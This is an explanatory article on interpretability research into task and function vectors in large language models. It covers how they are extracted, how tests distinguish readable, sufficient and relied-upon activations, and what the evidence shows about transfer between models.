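# Do task vectors in large language models encode tasks in general? Extraction, tests and transfer between models

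## What it means to say that a vector encodes a task

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The model continues with "Yellow", although the prompt contains only two examples and does not name the task. Each worked pair is a *demonstration*, and the unanswered item at the end is the *query*. A model that receives only the query runs *zero-shot*, and "Corn →" on its own does not indicate that the answer should be a colour.

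In October 2023 two groups reported that a single vector (a list of numbers) from inside the model could replace the demonstrations in a prompt. They saved the vector while the model processed a prompt with demonstrations. When they inserted it into a run without demonstrations, the model often performed the task. Hendel and colleagues took the model's whole internal state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and called it a *task vector*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the average outputs of a few of the model's components and called the sum a *function vector*. The term *extracted vector* covers both. It is natural to say that such a vector encodes the task, and both groups said something close to that. How strong a claim this is depends on how these models work.

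### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and refines that vector through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the colour prompt, the final token is the arrow after "Corn", so information about the task has to reach the arrow's vector before the model can produce "Yellow".

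Layers change a token's vector only by adding to it. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is the *hidden state*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; layers write to it, and later layers read what earlier ones wrote.

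An *attention head* copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Nothing else in the model moves information between tokens, so any information from "Apple → Red" that reaches the final arrow must pass through attention heads. Todd and colleagues therefore searched among the heads. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model often used in this research, they built their function vectors from ten of the 448 heads (28 layers of 16).

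Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. We therefore have no reason to expect the 700th number in one model's hidden state to correspond to the 700th number in another's. This is the main obstacle to transferring a vector between models.

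### Reading and changing activations

An activation is any value the model computes on the way to its output. *Patching* means replacing an activation in one run with an activation saved from another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwriting its hidden state there with the saved one. If the answer becomes "Paris", the saved state was sufficient to produce that answer in that setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and causal mediation analysis, the term Todd and colleagues use.

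*Steering* adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, without overwriting the existing activations. It changes h(ℓ) to h(ℓ) + αv, where α sets the vector's strength.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as which task the prompt demonstrates, from a model's activations. Unlike patching and steering, probing does not intervene on the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats probes as correlational evidence until an intervention supports them.

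Activations can carry information about a task without reliably making the model perform it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish 14 tasks using the activations of Google's Gemma 3 models, and the probes could identify the task at tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers patched hidden states from various tokens into zero-shot runs, only those from a few positions, chiefly the colon just before the answer, reliably made the model perform the task. The hidden states that did this and those that did not are both *task representations* in the loose sense that they carry information about the task, and a probe alone could not have distinguished them.

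Another way to read a hidden state is the *logit lens*, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer, as if it were the final one, and lists the most likely tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, with examples from GPT-2. For a text that breaks off at "an aut", the lens shows "autoreceptor" as the leading completion at earlier layers and "autoregressive" at later ones. The post cautions that the lens gives a partial view. A hidden state can hold information that matters later but does not resemble any word.

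### One claim or five

The strongest wording is in the abstract of the first version of the paper by Todd and colleagues, which concludes that language models contain "internal abstractions of general-purpose functions". The abstract of the second version omits "general-purpose". The omission doesn't settle whether the functions are general-purpose, which is the point in dispute.

Todd and colleagues have in mind a comparison with programming, where many parts of a program can call the same general-purpose function. They open with the lambda calculus and the usefulness of letting a program carry references to its own functions. A reference is much smaller than the function it refers to. On their account, the vector only triggers a procedure, which the rest of the model executes.

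Hendel and colleagues put the idea differently. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's output when it has both. Their proposal is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S)).

Here θ(S) is the task vector, which the early layers compute from the demonstrations, and f is what the remaining layers do with the query, given that vector. The equation requires that the vector not depend on the query and that f not use the demonstrations except through the vector. The architecture guarantees neither condition, because attention gives every layer access to both the query and the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues present the equation as a good approximation for the simple tasks they tried, and they say that the vector essentially represents the rule that the demonstrations describe.

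At full strength, then, "this vector encodes the task" amounts to five claims:

1. Inserting the vector causes the model to perform the task.
2. The model itself uses the vector when it works from demonstrations.
3. The vector is the same whatever form the prompt takes.
4. Such a vector exists for tasks of every kind.
5. The vector can move to another model and still work there.

Any of these can fail while others hold, and evidence for one often gets cited as if it supported the rest.

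Causation is the easiest to show. In a preliminary test, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's hidden states at layer 12 over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average to zero-shot runs on new words. The model gave correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They took this to suggest that the average "does encode the antonym task", but success on about a quarter of the words is weak evidence for that claim. Their function vectors did considerably better, but even a perfect score would show only that adding the vector is enough to make the model perform the task.

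Showing that an inserted vector makes a model perform a task would leave open whether the model relies on that vector in ordinary use. A zero-shot run has no demonstrations, so no information from them competes with the inserted vector. The later layers respond to the vector, but they might normally get information about the task by another route, or by several at once. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

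Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. One is that the system uses the information to perform its task. Another is that the pattern could get the property wrong, as a vector would if it stood for synonyms after the model had processed demonstrations of antonyms. The 2025 paper rejects the criterion about error, so philosophers do not agree on the full list. The use criterion matters most for extracted vectors, and zero-shot insertion does not test it.

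A vector can cause a model to perform a task without encoding the task in a form that is independent of the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. If a vector for "antonym" changes that much when the questions include answer options, it contains a good deal of information besides the concept itself.

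The original experiments could not have established that vectors encode every kind of task. Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with single-token answers and wrote that harder tasks might need something more elaborate than a single vector. Todd and colleagues used more than 40 tasks that they describe as relatively simple. Li and colleagues have since found two tasks on which task vectors work poorly. Both involve counting, such as how many items in a list of three are fruits. Gemma 3 improved at them with more demonstrations, but task vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy.

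### Four findings that go by the name of transfer

The last of the five claims needs more care, because researchers use "transfer across models" for at least four different findings.

The same extraction method works in several models. Todd and colleagues obtained function vectors from GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2, at sizes from 6 to 70 billion parameters, and Hendel and colleagues obtained task vectors from LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models. This is good evidence that extracted vectors are not a quirk of one network. But both groups extracted a separate vector from each model, so these results don't show whether GPT-J's antonym vector, for example, has anything in common with Llama 2's.

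Methods for extracting and inserting task vectors also work at similar depths in different models. Hendel and colleagues saw accuracy peak at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of three sizes. Todd and colleagues inserted their vectors about a third of the way up, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. These results help an experimenter choose which layers to try in a new model, but they don't show whether the vectors at those layers resemble each other across models.

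In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish *weak universality*, where different models arrive at similar algorithms however each one encodes them, from *strong universality*, where the internal representations themselves converge. Shared recipes and shared depths fit the weak version, for which they find reasonable support. They find less for the strong version, where the evidence comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have shown to be fragile.

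Some experimenters also align two models' activation spaces. They run both models on the same inputs and fit a map from one set of activations to the other, usually a matrix multiplication, sometimes with a constant added (an *affine map*). Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, illustrate why this can work. They compared two image models of equal width that had learned from different data. The models arranged the inputs in much the same pattern, but their raw activation vectors for any given input hardly resembled each other. A fitted rotation brought the vectors much closer together. The two models can also be related, as in O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, where the map runs from a base model to a fine-tuned version of that model.

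An alignment of this kind is fitted to the activation spaces as a whole, so a map could be accurate for most activations and still distort the particular direction that makes a model produce antonyms. Finding out requires passing the vector through the map and checking whether it makes the other model produce antonyms.

An encoding transfers between models only if a vector taken from one model makes another model perform the task. To test this, the experimenter extracts the vector from model A, translates it if the models' activation spaces differ, inserts it into model B and counts B's correct answers.

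Most published attempts at transfer between models have moved vectors other than task vectors. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) describes a linear map that carries steering vectors for concepts between different language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does something similar between Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, moving vectors that change the language of a reply from the smaller model to the larger one. The results fell into two groups, with transfer working well for some languages and poorly for others. The two models also belong to the same *model family*, meaning that one developer built them to a shared design, usually with a shared tokenizer. The language of a reply is also simpler to transfer than a rule inferred from demonstrations.

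Transfer between models has been studied less for task vectors in the sense of Hendel and colleagues. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, call it "largely unexplored". They report that applying vectors from a larger model to a smaller one improved the smaller model's classification accuracy by 6.4%.

Li and colleagues call a task representation "transferrable" when it works in another run of the same model. The term could be mistaken for a claim about transfer between models, but no second model is involved.

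"Task vector" also refers to a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Ilharco and colleagues introduced that use in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), and Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for something in activation space. The weight difference has its own transfer literature, which includes the paper by Son and colleagues and, despite its title, *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025).

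## Extracting a vector from demonstrations

The hidden state at the last token of a prompt mixes information about the task and the query, so a vector for the task alone must exclude the query information. Hendel and colleagues did this by putting a dummy query in the prompt, while Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts with different queries. Neither method was based on the other, and Todd and colleagues note on their project page that both preprints appeared on the same day.

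### Moving one hidden state

To test their equation, T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S)), Hendel and colleagues had to keep the query out of the task vector θ and the demonstrations out of f. They did this with two runs:

1. Write a prompt that contains the demonstrations and a dummy query x′. After the colour examples, this could be "Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the hidden state of the final arrow after layer L. This is θ.
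3. Start a new run on the real query alone, "Corn →", and overwrite the arrow's hidden state at layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

The dummy query helps prevent patching from succeeding just by copying the answer. If the first run had contained "Corn →", the arrow's state at layer L might already have held the answer "Yellow", and patching would then have carried over that answer instead of the rule. With "Plum" in its place, any answer carried over is the colour of a plum, which is wrong for corn. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, which would have made a dummy unnecessary, but this worked poorly.

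The second run contains no demonstrations, so the later layers receive only θ and the query. The token after the real query could be anything, since the patch overwrites it. Hendel and colleagues tried different values for the layer L and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, which is a set of examples reserved for choosing such settings.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" reports tests of 18 tasks in seven models: LLaMA at three sizes, GPT-J, and Pythia at three sizes. The tasks include giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating single words, forming gerunds and naming capitals. With the task vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their normal in-context accuracy, while zero-shot runs reached only 10 to 20%.

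The results behind these averages vary considerably. GPT-J gave the next letter correctly every time with the task vector but only 86% of the time with demonstrations. The smallest Pythia model translated Spanish words into English about as well with the vector (76%) as with demonstrations (82%), but from English to Spanish it scored 76% with demonstrations and only 26% with the vector. The vector also added little to some of the high scores. LLaMA 7B picked the first item from a list 98% of the time with the vector, but 87% of the time with neither vector nor demonstrations.

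Hendel and colleagues then ran a conflicting-task test, in which they restored the full demonstrations of task A to the prompt but overwrote the arrow's state at layer L with a vector for task B, which takes the same kind of input. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense, the model produced the past tense for 96% of verbs without intervention. After the researchers injected a vector for gerunds, it produced the gerund for 95%. A vector for uppercase letters overrode demonstrations of the next letter 77% of the time, and a vector for the first item of a list overrode demonstrations of the last item 78% of the time.

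The later layers could have attended to the demonstrations again and gone back to task A, but they mostly did not. The list result is weaker evidence than the other two, because a model that tends to output the first item might do so once the patch erases the information about "last", whatever the new vector contains. That doesn't explain the gerunds or uppercase letters, which LLaMA 7B never produced zero-shot.

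### Adding up selected heads

Todd and colleagues wanted to know which components carry the task to the final token, and they built their vector from those components only. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts with ten demonstrations of a task t that the model completes correctly. For each attention head h, average its output at the last token over this set of prompts P: ā(h, t) = (1/|P|) Σ a(h, p).
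2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the labels, so that each input in the demonstrations has a random output beside it.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt q and replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. The causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer y: CIE(h, q) = Pr(y | q, with a(h) set to ā(h, t)) − Pr(y | q).
4. Average this quantity over all corrupted prompts and all tasks. The result, AIE(h), is the head's average indirect effect.
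5. Take the set H of heads with the highest AIE and sum their average outputs for the task: v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), over the heads h in H.

Shuffling the labels removes only the relation between inputs and outputs. The format stays intact and the model still sees what answers look like, so a head should score highly mainly by supplying that relation. Each head has a small effect on its own. In GPT-J, the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points on average.

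AIE is an average over tasks, so all tasks share one set of heads, and the vectors for "antonym" and "capital city" differ only in what those heads output. Todd and colleagues stopped at ten heads in GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off around there. They used more heads in larger models, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They then added v(t) to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. This table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

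| Model | Shuffled labels, without vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, without vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

These percentages count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector reproduced a little over half of the model's in-context successes. If a model gets 60% of queries right with demonstrations, a vector that reproduces half of those successes and no others produces correct answers to 30% of all queries. When Todd and colleagues removed the filter in GPT-J, accuracy dropped only slightly, and only on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't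 explain the effect. The scoring is also lenient because the model needs to produce only the first token of a multi-token answer.

The gap between the 57.5% and the 80 to 90% that Hendel and colleagues report is not good evidence that task vectors work better, because the two groups used different tasks and prompt formats. Hendel and colleagues also searched for the best layer, while Todd and colleagues fixed theirs at a third of the model's depth.

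Todd and colleagues also tried the averaged hidden state from their preliminary antonym test on all six tasks in GPT-J. On prompts with shuffled labels, it raised accuracy to 79.5%, not far behind the function vector. On zero-shot prompts, it reached only 9.5%, against 5.5% with no vector. Prompts with shuffled labels still show the format and the kind of answer the task calls for, so the vector has much less to supply. Testing only on these prompts would have made the two vectors look nearly equivalent.

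### Other ways to choose the heads

The search over heads is slow because GPT-J needs a separate run for each of its 448 heads on every corrupted prompt. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella propose a ranking that avoids those runs. They start from the premise that a head's output on a task prompt includes what the head would have written at that token regardless of the task.

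They first estimate this habitual output from ordinary text. For each head, they average how much attention one type of token pays to another (all occurrences of "October" count as one type) and combine this with the average content that each type supplies. The result, which they call the *mean field*, predicts what the head typically adds at a given token, such as the colon that ends their task prompts. A head's deviation on a task is then

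r(h) = (average output of h at the final colon of the task prompts) − (mean-field prediction for h at a colon).

The method selects the attention heads with the longest r(h). It can also build the vector by summing the heads' deviations instead of their raw outputs. The measurement takes one run per task prompt and needs no corrupted prompts.

Adler and colleagues compared this with causal selection in Gemma-2-2B, taking the top ten of the model's 208 heads under each ranking. For each task, they extracted vectors from 20 of the 60 word pairs, tested on the other 40, and repeated this with three different splits. The table gives the share of zero-shot queries that the model answered correctly.

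| Task | Causal heads, raw outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, raw outputs | Mean-field heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

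The two rankings had only two or three heads out of ten in common. The causal heads were in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads in layers 6 to 9. Neither set was better overall. The mean-field heads failed completely on capitals and currencies, and the causal heads did badly on French. With the causal heads, subtracting the habitual output helped on every task except capitals, where it made no difference, so it looks like an easy improvement to the original method.

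The causal method may have been at a disadvantage here. Adler and colleagues ranked heads separately for each task, using 20 clean and 10 corrupted prompts. Todd and colleagues used 100 clean and 25 corrupted prompts per task and pooled the scores of 18 tasks. Adler and colleagues also note that causal scores are noisier when the model can predict the answer despite the shuffled labels. In Gemma-2-2B, the correct antonym had an average probability of 0.35 on corrupted prompts, compared with 0.04 for the correct French word.

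The disagreement mostly disappears in GPT-J. Mean-field selection found seven of the ten heads from Todd and colleagues for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses, and the two sets of heads gave statistically indistinguishable accuracy on all three tasks. Ten heads chosen at random gave accuracy between 0.00 and 0.01, so the choice of heads matters, although more than one set works.

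Both rankings are used to find heads with a large influence, but that influence can be in the wrong direction. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three small Pythia models on prompts that pair two digits with a label, A or B, according to a hidden rule such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". Some of the heads that responded to the labels pushed the model towards the correct answer, and others pushed it away. Wang calls the first group *writers* and the second *cancellers*. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

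In the smallest model, on one of the rule families, the effects of the two groups of heads almost balanced. Removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so testing all these heads together would have suggested that they had no effect.

Wang removed heads but did not build vectors from them, so what follows about extraction is inference. Ranking heads by AIE keeps the sign of each effect, so a head that lowers the probability of the correct answer falls to the bottom. A ranking by length, such as the mean-field ranking, ignores the sign and could select cancellers. Wang also found that one group of heads that acted as cancellers on the digit task supported correct answers on antonyms, which is a reason for caution about using one set of heads for every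 task.

### The remaining choices

**Whole state or selected heads.** A whole hidden state is much quicker to extract than a vector built from selected heads. Kwon and colleagues measured about 28 seconds for a task vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 199 seconds for a function vector. The whole state contains everything at that token, so it cannot miss a component that matters, but it also includes irrelevant information such as the format of the prompt and traces of the dummy query. Selected heads give a narrower vector and reveal where the information comes from, but the result depends on how the heads are ranked, as the figures for Gemma-2-2B show.

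A vector can either replace the arrow's hidden state or be added to it. Replacing the state erases any information about the real query that it held by layer L, but the model can recover because later layers can still read the query's own tokens, which are unchanged. Adding keeps the existing state, which suits prompts that look nothing like the original demonstrations, and Todd and colleagues used it to carry their vectors into new templates and ordinary prose. Adding a whole hidden state works poorly, judging by the 9.5% result. This may be because the receiving state already contains most of what all hidden states at that position have in common, and adding an average state duplicates it.

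The heads in a function vector sit in different layers, but Todd and colleagues add the sum of their outputs at a single layer. They also tried adding each head's output at its own layer. In GPT-J this worked about equally well overall, though it was worse for French and better for past tenses. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues found that separate insertion worked clearly better, with an average accuracy of 0.57 against 0.44 for the sum. *Beyond Plain Demos* (2025), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease, also criticises single-layer insertion, arguing that its effect does not spread far enough through the prompt. Adding the sum at one layer is still useful, because trying different layers shows where the vector stops working.

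Todd and colleagues add the function vector at its natural size, but later experimenters often multiply it by a factor α first. Adler and colleagues used a factor of 2 in GPT-J and a factor of 10 in Gemma-2-2B when inserting heads separately. A larger factor can make a vector change the answer when it would otherwise be too weak. But at ten times its natural size, the vector is far from anything the same heads contribute on average when the model reads demonstrations, so success at that strength is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

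Searching over strengths also makes results harder to compare. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each vector by its highest accuracy over a range of layers and strengths. This is a reasonable way to test whether a vector can work at all, but it tends to overstate the vector's accuracy unless the experimenter picks the settings on one set of queries and reports accuracy on another. Adler and colleagues instead fixed the layer and strength once for all the methods they compared.

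Todd and colleagues used ten demonstrations per prompt, Wang and colleagues used three, five or ten, and Kwon and colleagues used 30 for text classification. Using more demonstrations helps to rule out other tasks that would fit a smaller set. For example, in a task that capitalises first letters, the pair "Paris → Paris" also fits simple copying, and a prompt with only two or three demonstrations might contain few pairs that distinguish the two tasks.

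Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts, which removes the effects of each prompt's particular wording. A vector from a single prompt keeps those effects, which Wang and colleagues want because they study how individual demonstrations contribute to the vector. A single-prompt vector is also closer to what the model has available when it answers one user's prompt.

### Signs of a failed extraction

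Choosing the wrong layer produces recognisable errors. At the lowest layer, the arrow's state contains only the arrow, so patching it changes nothing and accuracy stays at the zero-shot level. At the top layer, the last token's state fully determines the next word, so patching it makes the model answer the dummy query and give the colour of a plum for "Corn →". At some layers in between, the state contains the task but not yet an answer, which fits the peak that Hendel and colleagues found in the middle layers.

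A function vector loses its effect when it is added at too late a layer. In Llama 2 70B, the effect dropped sharply after layer 48 of 80 and then came close to zero. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector triggers computation in later layers, since a vector that simply made certain words more likely should work just as well near the output.

Changing the dummy query can show whether a task vector depends on it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for each task from LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task formed a separate cluster in a two-dimensional plot. This is good evidence that the choice of dummy query doesn't outweigh the effect of the task. The dummy query could still affect the vector, because vectors within a cluster can differ considerably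 and still be closer to each other than to those in the next cluster. Changing the dummy query and measuring accuracy again is a more direct test and takes little compute.

The most common sign of failure is accuracy that barely exceeds zero-shot. On eight classification datasets, for instance, Kwon and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B reached 60.0% with function vectors, against 59.2% zero-shot and 83.0% with demonstrations. A vector's score therefore has to be reported with zero-shot accuracy, to show how much the vector adds, and with in-context accuracy, because no vector can be expected to encode a task that the model fails even with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues left such tasks out for GPT-J, but the function vector still had little effect on four of the remaining ones: lowercasing a first letter, naming an athlete's sport, synonyms and sentiment.

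Accuracy can also miss a mismatch between what the vector does and what the demonstrations do. Kwon and colleagues therefore compare whole probability distributions. For each query x, they take the model's probabilities for the possible labels when it has the demonstrations Z, and again when it has only the vector v. They then compute

d = E[ KL( P(· | x, Z) ‖ P(· | x, v) ) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and E is the average over queries. Across four datasets and two models, a lower d went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6 in size. The measure needs no correct answers. It also penalises a vector that gets a query right where the demonstrations would have led the model astray, which accuracy rewards. For someone asking whether the vector captures what the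 model took from the demonstrations, that is an advantage.

Wrong answers can also show what a vector conveys. When Adler and colleagues injected a vector for capital cities into GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, the model named a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost always the wrong one. The vector had conveyed what kind of answer to give without getting the model to find the right capital for each country. Someone measuring only accuracy would have counted this as a plain failure.

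A low score may reflect the extraction method rather than the model. If Adler and colleagues had tried only the mean-field ranking, they might have concluded that Gemma-2-2B has no usable vector for capitals.

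## Checking whether the model itself uses the vector

Testing whether a model itself uses an extracted vector requires distinguishing three properties of an activation. The activation is *readable* if a probe or the logit lens can recover the task from it, and *sufficient* if inserting it makes the model perform the task. The model *relies on* the activation if removing it from an ordinary run with demonstrations would lower accuracy.

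Reliance is the hardest of the three to establish. A model can hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may not change the model's output even if the model uses that copy.

### Tokens that reveal the task but do not produce it

In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues could read the task from states throughout the prompt, but the states sufficient to make the model perform it were mainly at the colon just before the answer. Their prompts mark each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:", so the same format tokens recur in every demonstration of every task.

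Once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, the probes were almost perfect at all these tokens. But patching the "Q", the "A", the line break or the earlier colon onto its counterpart in a zero-shot prompt restored almost no tasks. The few exceptions included picking the first word of a list, where the model can answer correctly by copying the start of the input.

A probe might identify the task from vocabulary alone, since only the translation prompts contain French words. Li and colleagues checked this with nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or picking its middle word, and the probes remained accurate. Probes trained only on the other format tokens could also identify the task from the final colon, with perfect accuracy on most tasks and about 75 to 80% on the list tasks. The information that identifies the task therefore takes much the same form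 in a token whether or not patching that token works.

Position accounts for part of the difference. The researchers took the state at the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, and patched it onto the final colon of a zero-shot prompt. This partly restored performance on some tasks, although patching the same state at its own position had almost no effect. The state evidently contains information that later layers can use when it is placed at the token where the model produces the answer.

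The model may therefore still use the other tokens, despite their near-zero results. In a prompt with demonstrations, the final colon can receive information from dozens of earlier tokens at once, but patching one "Q" in an otherwise bare prompt supplies information from only one.

Even the state at the final colon is not always sufficient for the task. For 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy with the task vector and few-shot accuracy (accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt) rose roughly together as demonstrations were added. In the other two tasks, which involved counting items in a list, the vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy. The models had learned to count from the demonstrations, so they probably relied on something at other tokens or in other layers that the patch doesn't supply. The patch may also have overwritten information about the list that earlier layers had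 computed.

In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, the exceptions by the same criterion were two counting tasks, English-to-French translation, and picking the first of five words. The last two were not exceptions in Gemma 3, so whether one state is enough depends on the model as well as the task. Function vectors showed the same pattern across tokens in Qwen3, but the researchers could not get them to work zero-shot in Gemma 3.

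Patching is also less effective for longer answers. Li and colleagues gave the models tasks such as translating one word into French and then giving the antonym of another, so that "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop". Patching the final colon produced the first part of such answers but little of the rest. When the same task repeated, as in finding three antonyms in a row, the effect lasted longer but often still faded.

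They then patched the comma before a later part of a mixed answer. A state from the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations made the next part correct in 20 to 46% of cases, depending on the model, while a state from the colon did so in under 1%. The comma patch had almost no effect on the part after that. The models therefore seem to form a new task representation shortly before each part of the answer when the prompt contains demonstrations. For tasks like these, the model uses a vector from the final colon at most for the next step.

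### Overwriting one position or many

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report a sharper difference between probing and patching results. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as uppercasing a word, writing it twice, counting its letters or doubling a number. Their probe on the last token of the demonstrations identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards.

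They averaged that token's hidden state over ten prompts for a source task and patched the average into prompts that demonstrated a different, target task. The model never switched to the source task, whichever of the 28 layers they patched. Patching the first token of the query never made it switch either.

Overwriting many positions worked for some pairs of tasks. Replacing every demonstration token at layer 8 made the model uppercase the query on 96% of 50 prompts that demonstrated writing a word twice. Replacing only the demonstrated outputs gave 94%, and replacing only the inputs gave 0%.

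The 96% comes from a single pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, replacing the outputs switched the task 16.7% of the time on average, and replacing all demonstration tokens reached 50% for only seven pairs. One of those seven is weak evidence of transfer. The uppercase task transferred perfectly into prompts that demonstrated doubling, but the queries in those prompts are numbers, which uppercasing leaves unchanged, so the model only had to copy its input.

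Cheng and Zhang's experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that in-context tasks, unlike facts, require coordinated changes at many positions. They patched the last demonstration token, the separator after it and the first token of the query, but not the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues extract and insert their vector. Given the results for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, we would expect patching to fail at the positions they chose.

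The conflicting-task test by Hendel and colleagues also included competing demonstrations, and patching one position was usually enough there, so the demonstrations can't explain the difference. Cheng and Zhang suggest that extracted vectors work because averaging over prompts gathers distributed information. That might apply to function vectors, but a task vector comes from only one prompt.

The results are compatible if the task is encoded at the demonstrated outputs in the early layers and attention heads then gather it at the last token. Todd and colleagues observed that the ten heads behind GPT-J's function vectors attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs. The many-position patch also worked best at about 30% of the depth in all four models that Cheng and Zhang tried. In Llama-3.2-3B, the patch's success rate fell from 96% at layer 8 to 10% at layer 16, as expected if the information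 had already moved to the last token.

Their tests of necessity need similar care. Setting the last demonstration token's state to zero left accuracy at 100%, but the remaining demonstration tokens still carried the task. Replacing ten of about 19 output tokens switched the task only 10% of the time, while replacing all of them switched it 90% of the time, probably because the untouched outputs were likewise enough to keep the model on its original task.

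Adding noise at the first query token in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 53 to 100%, and Cheng and Zhang infer that this position is necessary for the task. But the token is part of the word that the model has to transform, so noise there would ruin the answer even if the model's information about the task were intact.

### What a vector looks like as words

The logit lens can also turn an extracted vector into a list of words. When Hendel and colleagues did this with task vectors from LLaMA 13B, some of the top ten tokens described the task. The vector for capitals gave "Paris", "capital" and "cities", and the vector for French-to-English translation gave "English" and "equivalent". None of the words describing the task had appeared in the prompts. The lists also contained "Mason", "Santi" and "gram", so the task would have been hard to guess from some of the lists.

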